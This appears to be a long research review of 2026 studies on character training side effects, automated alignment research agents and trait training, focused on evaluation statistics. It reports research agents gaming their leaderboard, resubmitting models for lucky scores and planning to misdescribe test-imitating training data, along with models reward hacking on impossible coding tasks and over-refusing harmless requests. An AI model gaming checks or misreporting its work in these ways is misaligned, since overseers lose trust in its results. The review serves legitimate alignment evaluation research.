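The most worrying side effect was that the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training an apparently harmless style can affect safety.

Some of the 140 points probably come from judges that took sarcasm literally. In one of the paper's examples, another AI offers to help the model hide its growing control over a city's traffic signals. The sarcastic model mocks the idea, saying that it would be turning into "an autonomous traffic dictator", and the judge takes this as a preference for causing harm through concealment. In another example, the model ridicules a plan to sabotage a software update, and the judge reads the reply as support for sabotage.

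EigenBench's weighting may add to the problem. On the misalignment scale, the models that score as most misaligned, including the sarcastic one, have the most influence as judges. Kumar and colleagues recognise that misaligned models may be poor judges and suggest giving every judge equal weight in such cases.

The link between sarcasm and misalignment did not appear in the prompted model's results. Judges treated its sarcasm as an obvious performance, with more exaggeration and mock enthusiasm than the trained model's. Prompting may have had a smaller side effect than training, or the prompted model's jokes may have been easier to recognise.

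*Context Awareness* tested the same trained characters by fine-tuning each model on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then asking unrelated questions to see whether the harm had spread. The plain Qwen model gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. Every character lowered this rate, and even the sarcastic one lowered it to 5.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the goodness and loving characters gave no severely misaligned answers in 1,200, but 17.2% of the sarcastic character's answers were severely misaligned. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how well characters withstand later harmful training, and the grader was again a language model that could misread sarcasm. Still, the large difference between Qwen and Llama means that a regression check on one model can't be relied on for another.

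### Whether prompting or training has worse side effects

*Side Effects of Character Training* is inconsistent about whether prompting or training has stronger side effects. Its list of contributions describes prompting as having "somewhat intensified side effects" compared with training, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. Every trained character except goodness lowered the goodness score, whereas several prompts raised it. Only training linked sarcasm with misalignment. Prompts could have caused larger changes elsewhere in the table, but the discussion of the results gives no example.

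As with any regression check, a developer has to decide beforehand which unintended changes count as losses. Averaging all the changes would let gains cancel out losses, while averaging their sizes would count a welcome change, such as a loving model becoming less sarcastic, as harm.

It is also unclear which models the trained table covers. According to the main text, Kumar and colleagues used the finished models that Maiya and colleagues released. According to the appendix, the table uses models from the end of distillation, which would leave out introspection. A separate experiment, which followed the loving character through training, suggests that the omission matters. Most of the gain came early in distillation, but introspection changed the model further and produced the highest loving score. The scores for other characters also kept shifting during training. Goodness, for example,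 was already lower after distillation.

### Giving a trained model another character's prompt

Developers who use a model with a trained character may add a system prompt that conflicts with that character. Kumar and colleagues tested the models trained to be loving, sarcastic and misaligned with each of the three prompts. They scored the nine combinations on all three constitutions and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the training and how much from the prompt.

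For each constitution, the calculation averages the scores for each trained model across its three prompts and measures how far these averages lie from the overall mean:

SS_training = 3 × Σ (average for a trained model − overall mean)²

SS_prompt is the same sum for the three prompts. The share due to training is SS_training / (SS_training + SS_prompt).

| Scored on | Share due to training | Share due to prompt |
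|---|---|---|
| All three pooled | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |

A loving prompt removed most of the harmful behaviour from the misaligned model, while the loving model stayed loving under harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues find this encouraging and attribute the difference to Qwen's earlier training.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than the individual scores, because the calculation leaves out any effect that depends on a particular combination of training and prompt. The following misalignment scores are invented.

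| | Loving prompt | Misaligned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving model | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned model | 0 | 100 |

Here the formula (with 2 in place of 3) attributes 50% each to training and the prompt, although neither has any effect without the other. It leaves out their interaction, which accounts for a third of the total variation. A developer would want to know about this interaction because it shows whether a prompt can repair a badly trained model.

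The shares of variation attributed to the model and the prompt also depend on how much the chosen models and prompts differ. Chang and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to five leading models with five prompted personas, and attributed 79% of the variation to the prompt and 21% to the model, almost the reverse of the pooled result. Their models were all general-purpose assistants, whereas Kumar and colleagues used models trained to have opposing characters. Neither split shows whether training or prompting is stronger in general.

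The loving prompt also does not make the misaligned model safe. In tests by Maiya and colleagues, a single sentence from the user often made a prompted model drop its character. A user might be able to cancel the loving prompt in the same way and bring back the trained behaviour.

### Signs of change beneath the role-play

A model that plays a character may still represent the world as it did before. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this by having Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. The paper uses probes on the model's activations to measure whether false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, look more like true statements. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

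With a prompt alone, the model took on the figure's identity in 100% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace. Training could not improve on that, so these questions would be useless as a target. On open questions about the figure's worldview, the prompted model averaged 59 out of 100. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised this average to 87, but moved the probe's scores for the false claims only 0.05 towards the true end of its scale.

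Training by the method of Maiya and colleagues moved the probe scores for the false claims by 0.12. The difference between the methods was much clearer when the researchers presented one of the false claims as the model's own statement and then challenged it. The model with simple fine-tuning stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 62% for the character-trained model. Both models also had the figure's description in their prompts, so these results combine training with prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may respond to something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even by the probes' measure, the false claims remained well short of registering as true.

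### Weaker characters in tool use

The training described so far consisted of conversations and reflections, but developers increasingly use models as agents that carry out tasks with tools. A small independent experiment in 2026 tested whether the characters carried over to this kind of work. It used all three of Maiya and colleagues' models and ten of the 11 characters, omitting the misaligned character. Each model received a task and a long list of tools, and worked until it sent an email. The same classifier as before was then used to predict the character from the text of the email.

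| Setting and training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Conversation, full character training | 0.86–0.94 |
| Email from a tool-using task, full character training | 0.29–0.55 |
| Email from a tool-using task, distillation only | 0.18–0.26 |
| Email from a tool-using task, no character training | about 0.09 (chance) |

Character training still had an effect, and introspection again added to it, but much of the character disappeared. The classifier was trained on conversations, so it might have been bad at classifying emails. To check this, the experimenter removed the tools and asked the models to draft the email in an ordinary conversation. The characters were easier to recognise there, which suggests most of the drop came from the tool-using set-up and a smaller part from the email format.

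It would matter more if a model's honesty or concern for people, rather than its sarcasm in business emails, faded when it began to act. But this experiment examined only the wording of emails, not the models' choices. The result may also be particular to small models trained mainly on chat. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, training a much larger model to give ethical advice in conversation improved its conduct as an agent. The experiment also had no prompted baseline, so we don't know whether a constitution in the system prompt would have held up better than training once the models started using tools.

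## Automated alignment researchers: score thresholds and a capability check

Choosing tests by their baseline scores requires a lower and an upper limit. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives numbers for both. In the study, AI agents devised training for ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and improved the scores for all ten. But the study measured improvement over the untrained model without a prompted baseline, so we don't know how much of it an instruction would have produced. The study also checked for losses in other abilities, but the check could miss a drop of ten points.

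### How the agents worked

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, a separate group of agents first surveyed earlier research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, then chooses a training method to try.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before any results exist.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, reads the code and blocks methods that use test data or answers written by a stronger model.
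4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to see.

The agents knew which tests counted and how the untrained model had scored on each, but they never saw the test questions. They proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures. The table shows the best method's gain, reported by Chen and colleagues, as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

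| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5 2B | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma 2 2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5 2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4 mini | 67% |
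| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo 3 7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4 mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo 3 7B | 39% |
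| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% |

Each figure is the best of between 44 and 221 attempts, so luck has probably inflated it a little.

### Rules for admitting a test

Chen and colleagues paired a failure with a target model only if every safety test for that failure met three conditions:

- The untrained model scored below 0.9 out of 1, so that there was room to improve.
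- It scored above 0.05, because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks some ability the test requires. Alignment training would not supply it.
- The test had at least 25 separately graded items. If a program had generated many versions of one scenario, they counted as a single item.

They also read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test to confirm that the marking was correct and that the model had understood the task. This guards against broken tests, which a search for low scores tends to pick out. The numerical limits alone would not exclude them, since a faulty grader can easily produce a score of 0.3.

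On the smallest tests allowed, which have 25 items, one correct answer gives a score of 0.04 and two give 0.08, so a single lucky answer could decide whether a test meets the lower limit. Most tests were larger, with about 200 items on average.

When several models qualified for the same failure, the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve. This favours models that scored low by chance, but the effect should be small. If five models were equally good and each took four tests of 200 questions, the lowest average would be only about two points below the true value.

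All three conditions concern the plain score, so a test on which the untrained model scored 0.30 by itself and 0.88 with a good instruction would easily qualify, even though it would be a poor target by the rule of thumb about low prompted scores.

### Measuring the share of the gap closed

The study's measure of success on a single test is the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (trained score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

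The best possible score is 1. A closed fraction of 1 means a perfect score, 0 means no change, and a negative value means training made the model worse. A gain of 0.2 closes a larger fraction when the starting score is higher.

| Baseline | Trained score | Gain | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 |

Measuring improvement as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score makes results comparable across tests with different baselines, but it magnifies noise on tests that are already nearly solved. A baseline of 0.88 on 200 questions leaves only 24 wrong answers, so correcting one closes about 4% of the gap, compared with about half a per cent when the baseline is 0.10.

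Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on each test. For three tests, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two tests and none on the third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by mastering one test and ignoring another.

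In an extra experiment on sycophancy, the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on public data. Their best method closed 41.0% of the gap on a test of flattering feedback but only 1.5% on a test built from people's accounts of their personal conflicts. The geometric mean over all the tests was 6.0%. When the agents could use any kind of training, their best method closed 67.7% of the gap on the feedback test and 33.3% on the conflict test, and the geometric mean rose to 26.4%. Most of the improvement in the overall score came from the conflict test, which was the harder of the two.

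The geometric mean has its own weakness, which is that it is very sensitive to small changes on the worst test. Suppose a method closes half the gap on two tests, and the third has 200 questions and a baseline of 0.5. If the method gains one correct answer on the third test, the overall score is 13.6%. If it gains three, the score is 19.6%. Two lucky answers can move a method well up the leaderboard. Some agents noticed this. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none became a reported result.

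### The missing prompted baseline

The baseline in the formula can be the untrained model with or without a prompt. For example, a hypothetical model scores 0.4 without a prompt, 0.7 with one, and 0.8 after training. Training has closed 67% of the gap measured from the unprompted score, but 33% of the gap measured from the prompted score.

A proposal in the study's appendix suggests that prompting would have had some effect. For comparison with the agents, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 training ideas covering seven of the failures. The best human proposal for deception cites a published result in which a system prompt asking for honesty raised scores on the MASK benchmark by 8.8 to 12.2 points. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and it supplied all three of the tests that the agents used for deception. The proposal also recommended context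 distillation with an honesty instruction, so its author evidently expected the instruction to work.

If the untrained score were 0.5, a prompt that added ten points would close a fifth of the gap. Training closed 82% of the gap on deception, so it would probably still have been far ahead of the prompt. The comparison is much less certain for sycophancy, where training closed 26%, and is also worth checking for the three failures where it closed around 40%. Askell and colleagues and AxBench both found that prompts do more for larger models, so they may do less for these models, which is a reason to measure their effect. Measuring it would have taken a few extra test runs per failure and no training.

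The human ideas can't serve as a prompted baseline, because they were also training methods. Comparing them with the agents' methods also doesn't clearly show that the agents are better researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the best methods from repeated automated runs. But the human researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. An idea that failed the check on other abilities scored zero, and on three of the seven alignment failures no human idea scored above zero. An agent whose method failed could adjust it and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison between humans and agents is not direct.

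### Results on tests the agents did not see

Each failure also had a held-out test whose name and content the agents never learned. The test had to involve the same underlying problem in a different setting. For deception, for example, the agents worked with situations in which a model lies under pressure. A test in which the model lies because it was told to would not have qualified, since fixing one kind of lying might not fix the other.

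The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures. The strength of this evidence depends on how different each held-out test was. The one for prompt injection was substantially different, since it used an agent with tools instead of single messages. The one for power seeking used other games from the same collection of text adventures, and the one for privacy used another part of a benchmark the agents were already working on.

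For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the highest held-out score and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The improvement on the held-out test remained. In several cases the larger model also came from a different developer. The method for power seeking, for instance, went from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. These results make it less likely that the methods exploited a quirk of the original models.

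The held-out scores were used to help choose these methods, so a test that wasn't used for that is a better final check. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model converses with the target and invents situations meant to draw out bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conversed with the target and judged the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the same was true of the larger models.

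The size of the improvement could be quite different from that measured in the original tests. For two of the failures, the researchers audited four methods from different positions on the leaderboard, using 100 three-turn conversations per method. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
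| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the best method covered 86% of the distance from the untrained model's rating to the safest possible rating of 1, close to the 79% on the original tests. On deception, it covered only 28%, compared with 82% on the original tests, so a reader who knew only the original result would expect a far more honest model. Part of the difference may come from Petri's scoring, in which a single lie in an otherwise honest conversation produces a bad rating.

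The mid-scoring deception method also did as well in the audit as the top-scoring one, so the score gains between them may not have made the model any more honest. Chen and colleagues suggest that raising scores on these tests may stop improving honesty after a certain point, or that such small models might not be able to improve further. Because there were only four methods per failure, they treat the levelling-off as an open question.

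The study also has no compute-matched baseline, but the first two rows partly make up for this. If almost any further training reduced deception, the weakest method should have helped a little, but it made the model significantly worse.

### Training against a single test

To find out whether using several tests mattered, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It widened the gap by 11.9% on one of the two other tests the original team had used, and closed 2.0% of the gap on the other. The model had learned to resist one form of the attack but had become somewhat more vulnerable to another.

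Yet the same model closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out test, which involved an agent using tools. Looking only at that test, the researchers would have concluded that training against a single benchmark generalises very well. A single held-out evaluation can happen to resemble the target in the respects that matter, so a good result on it is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark of harmful requests. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On tests its team had not worked on, each team's winning model had an average score within 0.03 of the untrained model's. Each winning model scored better than the untrained model on one of these tests and worse on two.

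Models could also score well on a single test by refusing everything. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods they accepted. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, although the rules required at least 58%.

This is a problem if a researcher uses the rule of thumb about low prompted scores to find the one best target, because a low score doesn't show whether improvement on that test will carry over to others. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, similarly reports that the scores agents try to raise often fail to capture what the alignment task is meant to achieve. Using several dissimilar tests makes this less likely, although the deception results show that it can still happen with three tests from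 the same benchmark.

### A check that misses ten-point losses

Every trained model was also tested for ability on the same 300 questions from MMLU, 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. An IFEval answer counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

A method was rejected only if, on at least one of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model's score. With 200 questions, each interval extends roughly six points either side of the score, so the intervals separate only when the scores are about 12 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the smallest detectable drop at between 11 and 13 points.

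All ten winning methods passed the capability check, though all ten lowered IFEval scores. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for the methods targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, and GSM8K scores did for seven. The method for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points, and the one for social bias lowered it by 5.

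All ten IFEval scores fell, which is unlikely to be chance. If no method had a real effect on IFEval and the results were independent, the probability of ten falls would be about one in a thousand. The results aren't fully independent, because the ten failures share five starting models, so one lucky baseline score could make several trained models look worse. On the other hand, the check had already removed the methods with the largest drops.

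Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's summary says that the agents improved the target tests "without degrading capabilities", which the IFEval results contradict. The summary does warn that accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, but that warning doesn't cover instruction following, which the researchers did measure.

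The short paper on the best deception method suggests why instruction-following suffered. To resist pressure, a model has to ignore text such as an offer of a $200 tip for a pleasing answer. The agent foresaw that such training could teach a model to ignore everything added to a question, including a harmless request for a particular format, so it mixed in examples in which the model had to follow format instructions. The method was still among the five with the largest drops on IFEval.

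A loose check does more harm when the search is long. The agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure and kept the best one that passed. If stronger training reduces deception further but also weakens instruction-following more, the chosen method will tend to lose nearly as much as the check allows. Five drops within a few points of the limit fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Some agents also tried to get around the rules on data. One planned to describe its training examples as "genuinely generic" when they imitated the kinds of instruction found in IFEval. The researchers' monitoring flagged ten attempts to copy a test's format, and none reached the top three.

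### Comparing the same questions before and after

The check discards the useful information that comes from both models answering the same questions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions before and after training, with these invented results.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 140 | 20 |
| **Wrong before training** | 6 | 34 |

The score falls from 160 correct answers to 146, or from 80% to 73%. The 95% intervals are 74.5% to 85.5% for the first score and 66.8% to 79.2% for the second. These intervals overlap, so the method would pass.

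A paired comparison looks at what happened to each question. Let b be the number of answers that turned wrong, c the number that turned right, and n the number of questions. The change in the score and its standard error are:

change = (c − b) / n

standard error = √[ b + c − (c − b)² / n ] / n

The change is (6 − 20)/200, or −7 points. The standard error is √(26 − 0.98)/200, or 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the change, from about −12 to −2 points. The interval excludes zero, so these answers are good evidence of a loss, even though they passed the original check.

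The table compares three ways of analysing these results.

| Method | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each score | 74.5 to 85.5 and 66.8 to 79.2 | The intervals overlap, so the method passes |
| Interval for the change, as if each model had answered different questions | −15.3 to +1.3 | No significant loss |
| Paired interval for the change | −11.9 to −2.1 | Significant loss |

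The first method is the least sensitive because it requires that two separate margins of error not overlap, which is stricter than asking whether the difference could be zero. The second corrects this but still allows for one model having had easier questions, which is unnecessary because both models got the same ones. In a paired comparison, the 174 questions whose result didn't change add no uncertainty about the direction of the change.

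*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to report the gains from fine-tuning on sets of 100 questions. The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model. In the example above, the figure is 59%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose a related test that needs only the changed answers. If training had no overall effect, each changed answer would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong. The probability of at least 20 out of 26 turning wrong would then be about 0.5%. The test is based on one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two percentages from the same group of people.

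Kübler and colleagues developed their version for models that developers had compressed or otherwise altered to run faster. One such change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on about 25,000 questions by 0.79 points. The drop was about four paired standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. When they ran an unaltered model twice under identical settings, tiny numerical errors still switched 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong. A few changed answers are therefore no cause for alarm unless clearly more of them turn wrong than turn right.

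A paired test would almost certainly have caught the five large drops on IFEval. A fall of 9.5 points on 200 prompts means that 19 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For the paired interval to include zero, about 96 of the 200 answers would have had to change in one direction or the other, nearly as many as one would expect if the two models' answers were unrelated. The test requires no extra model runs, only a record of which questions each model got right.

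### How many questions a stricter check needs

Even a paired test doesn't show that a model has lost nothing. To show that, the researchers would need a non-inferiority margin, and 200 questions are too few for a tight one. If 13 answers had turned wrong and 13 had turned right, the score would not have changed, but the paired interval would still run from −5 to +5 points, which could only just satisfy a margin of five points.

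Singh gives a formula for planning the number of questions, where d is the share of answers expected to switch and m is the margin:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The first number in the brackets gives a model whose true loss equals the margin at most a 5% chance of approval. The second gives a model with no true loss an 80% chance. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required. If 13% of answers switch, as in the example, a five-point margin requires 322 questions and a two-point margin about 2,010.

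The number of questions needed depends on how many answers switch, not directly on how hard the questions are. For compressed models with a two-point margin, Singh gives about 800 questions for IFEval and 1,184 for GSM8K. Chen and colleagues used 200 questions from each.

Chen and colleagues kept the tests short because they had to run them on every submitted model and wanted results within minutes. They could have used the short test during the search, then run a longer, paired test on the few leading methods for each failure. This would take little compute compared with training hundreds of models. The longer test should use fresh questions, since some methods will have become leaders through lucky answers on the short one.

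### More checks, and a much larger model

In the main experiments, the agents worked on one failure at a time, so a method that reduced sycophancy could have made the model more deceptive without anyone noticing. The researchers therefore ran teams of 12 agents for a week on two larger models, GLM-4 32B and Qwen2.5 72B, and scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together in Petri audits of 548 conversations.

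They changed the scoring formula for these runs, because the geometric mean would have been zero if any one of the ten behaviours had failed to improve. The new score is the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved, multiplied by the fraction of the ten that improved. Improving all ten by 0.2 gives a score of 0.2, and so does improving only five by 0.4. Improving only one by 0.5 gives 0.05.

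The audit could also give a good score to a model that had not become safer in any useful sense. Chen and colleagues added a check for each way they expected this to happen, always comparing the trained model with the untrained one:

- **Coherence.** A model that produces gibberish says nothing harmful. A program rejected models whose replies were more often extremely short or repetitive.
- **Over-refusal.** A model can avoid harm by declining to help. A judge rated how far each model refused harmless requests.
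- **Evaluation awareness.** The judge looked for statements showing that the model had recognised a test, so silent recognition would escape the check.
- **Harm to other traits.** A method failed if any of the ten behaviours became significantly worse.

Over-refusal was the main obstacle. On GLM-4 32B, the highest-scoring method overall reached 48.0% but was rejected, and the best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. The rejected method was better on nine of the ten behaviours. For example, it closed 43.2% of the gap on giving help with harmful acts, compared with 9.4% for the accepted one. But on a scale from 1 to 10 for refusing harmless requests, it was rated 1.87, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model. Of the 73 methods that the checks rejected, 69 failed the over-refusal check.

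Both winners barely passed the over-refusal check. The rule rejected a method if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the upper end of the untrained model's interval. On GLM-4 32B, the two ends were equal to three decimal places, at 1.024. On Qwen2.5 72B, the winner passed by 0.001. A search that keeps the highest score will end up near whatever limit the checks allow, so researchers should set the limit at a loss they would accept.

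The checks found little conflict among the ten behaviours. On GLM-4 32B, 116 of 340 methods improved all ten, and only two failed the check for harm to other traits. But that check also counted only significant losses. Help with harmful acts got worse under 135 of the 340 methods, mostly by too little to fail it.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tried the approach on a model close to the best that Anthropic had released. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers used Petri to score all ten failures together, and rejected any attempt that increased over-refusal or evaluation awareness, or that significantly worsened any of the other failures.

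In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

Anthropic describes the new data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. This comparison favors the new data, because the normal procedure must also address many problems besides these ten failures, and the researchers measured only the ten. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 results on the same audit that guided the search. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

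The missing prompted baseline may matter more here than it did for the small models. Opus 4.8 is far better at following instructions than a model with 2 billion parameters, so giving the early version a paragraph of instructions to be honest, admit uncertainty and resist flattery might have closed a good part of the gap without training.

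## Training on beneficial traits: checking one change against many evaluations

Chen and colleagues gave each trained model only three tests of ability and had no compute-matched baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI on traits such as honesty, used a compute-matched baseline, and ran 53 alignment evaluations and four tests of ability. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 alignment evaluations, with no measured loss of ability. But they did not say which evaluations got worse, and prompting did better than training in the only comparison of the two that their data allow.

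### The training data and the control

A language model wrote the training conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 subject areas, including health, law and creative writing. The researchers steered it towards cases where neither a refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, and the change requires new firmware. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for appearances, or updates only a few robots that are charging, with a clear plan for stopping. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

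These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. The compute-matched baseline was trained with RL on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.406. This gain was expected because the test conversations were the same kind as the training data.

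The other 53 evaluations are more informative because researchers inside and outside OpenAI had built them separately, with different formats and graders. They cover deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The trained model scored 9.1 points higher on average. It was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three, with no clear difference on the other 20.

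### What the average leaves out

The paper neither names the three evaluations that got worse nor gives the size of the losses, and neither can be worked out from the average gain. Even serious losses on three evaluations would barely change the average. If the model lost 20 points on each, for example, those losses would have lowered the average gain only from 10.2 points to 9.1. A large improvement in avoiding unnecessary questions would also cancel out an equally large increase in deception.

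This matters more because scores on different alignment evaluations don't usually move together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. That is higher than expected by chance, but a model's score on one evaluation is still a poor predictor of its score on another. Gains on 44 evaluations therefore provide little reassurance about the other nine.

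Chance is also unlikely to explain all three losses. With 53 comparisons, two or three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if training had done nothing, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p ≤ 0.05 × (its position in the list) / 53

Every result up to that point counts as significant. Here 33 results passed, so the cut-off was about 0.03, and on average fewer than two of the 33 should be false alarms. The correction suits claims of improvement but not regression checks, because it makes a loss slightly harder to declare.

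The gain was smaller on the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have recognised some of the artificial tests, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement. Either way, 3.6 points is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

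### Refusals and ability

The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on a set of alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On a test of whether a model encourages emotional dependence, refusals rose from 7% to 40% and the score reached a perfect 1. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To see whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110. But seven of the 20 were built like the training data, and without them the average gain is 0.061. On three tests of deception and scheming, the change is close to zero (−0.003, +0.011 and +0.002). Refusing may have been the right response to some of the excluded questions, so this comparison could understate the improvement. Still, most of the trained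 model's gain on those three tests seems to have come from questions that at least one of the models refused.

The results on ability look better. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Baseline | Trained on traits | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
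| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

With a non-inferiority margin of two points, the first three results would pass and the last would not, because a loss of 3.5 points is still possible. The paper's statement that the training "does not impair instruction following" is therefore a little too strong, but the interval excludes losses as large as the ones Chen and colleagues found on IFEval.

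The model trained with 5% of its data replaced by conversations about honesty and caution scored seven points higher in software engineering, which is surprising. It might solve more tasks properly because it takes fewer shortcuts. The difference could also be luck, since results vary between training runs and the study's error bars cover variation between test samples but not between runs. If luck explains some of the coding gain, it could also explain some of the gains and losses in alignment.

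The researchers also checked whether a second model could still detect misbehaviour by reading the trained model's reasoning. Detection was at least as good on all three tests. In one test, which used impossible coding tasks, the models being compared cheated at similar rates (49.7% and 47.3%). The researchers found a large improvement on impossible coding tasks elsewhere in the paper, so that gain may depend on the set-up.

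### Training on health conversations alone

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, then tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the compute-matched baseline on 17 of them, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated a lot. It did significantly worse on one evaluation, which the paper again doesn't name. A model trained on everything except health and science improved on health evaluations.

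This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to answer particular kinds of question. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluations may be more similar to the training data than they look, since honesty about medical evidence and honesty about code could depend on the same tendency. They regard this as part of their hypothesis that, if a few broad tendencies govern behaviour in many settings, training them in one setting should help in the others.

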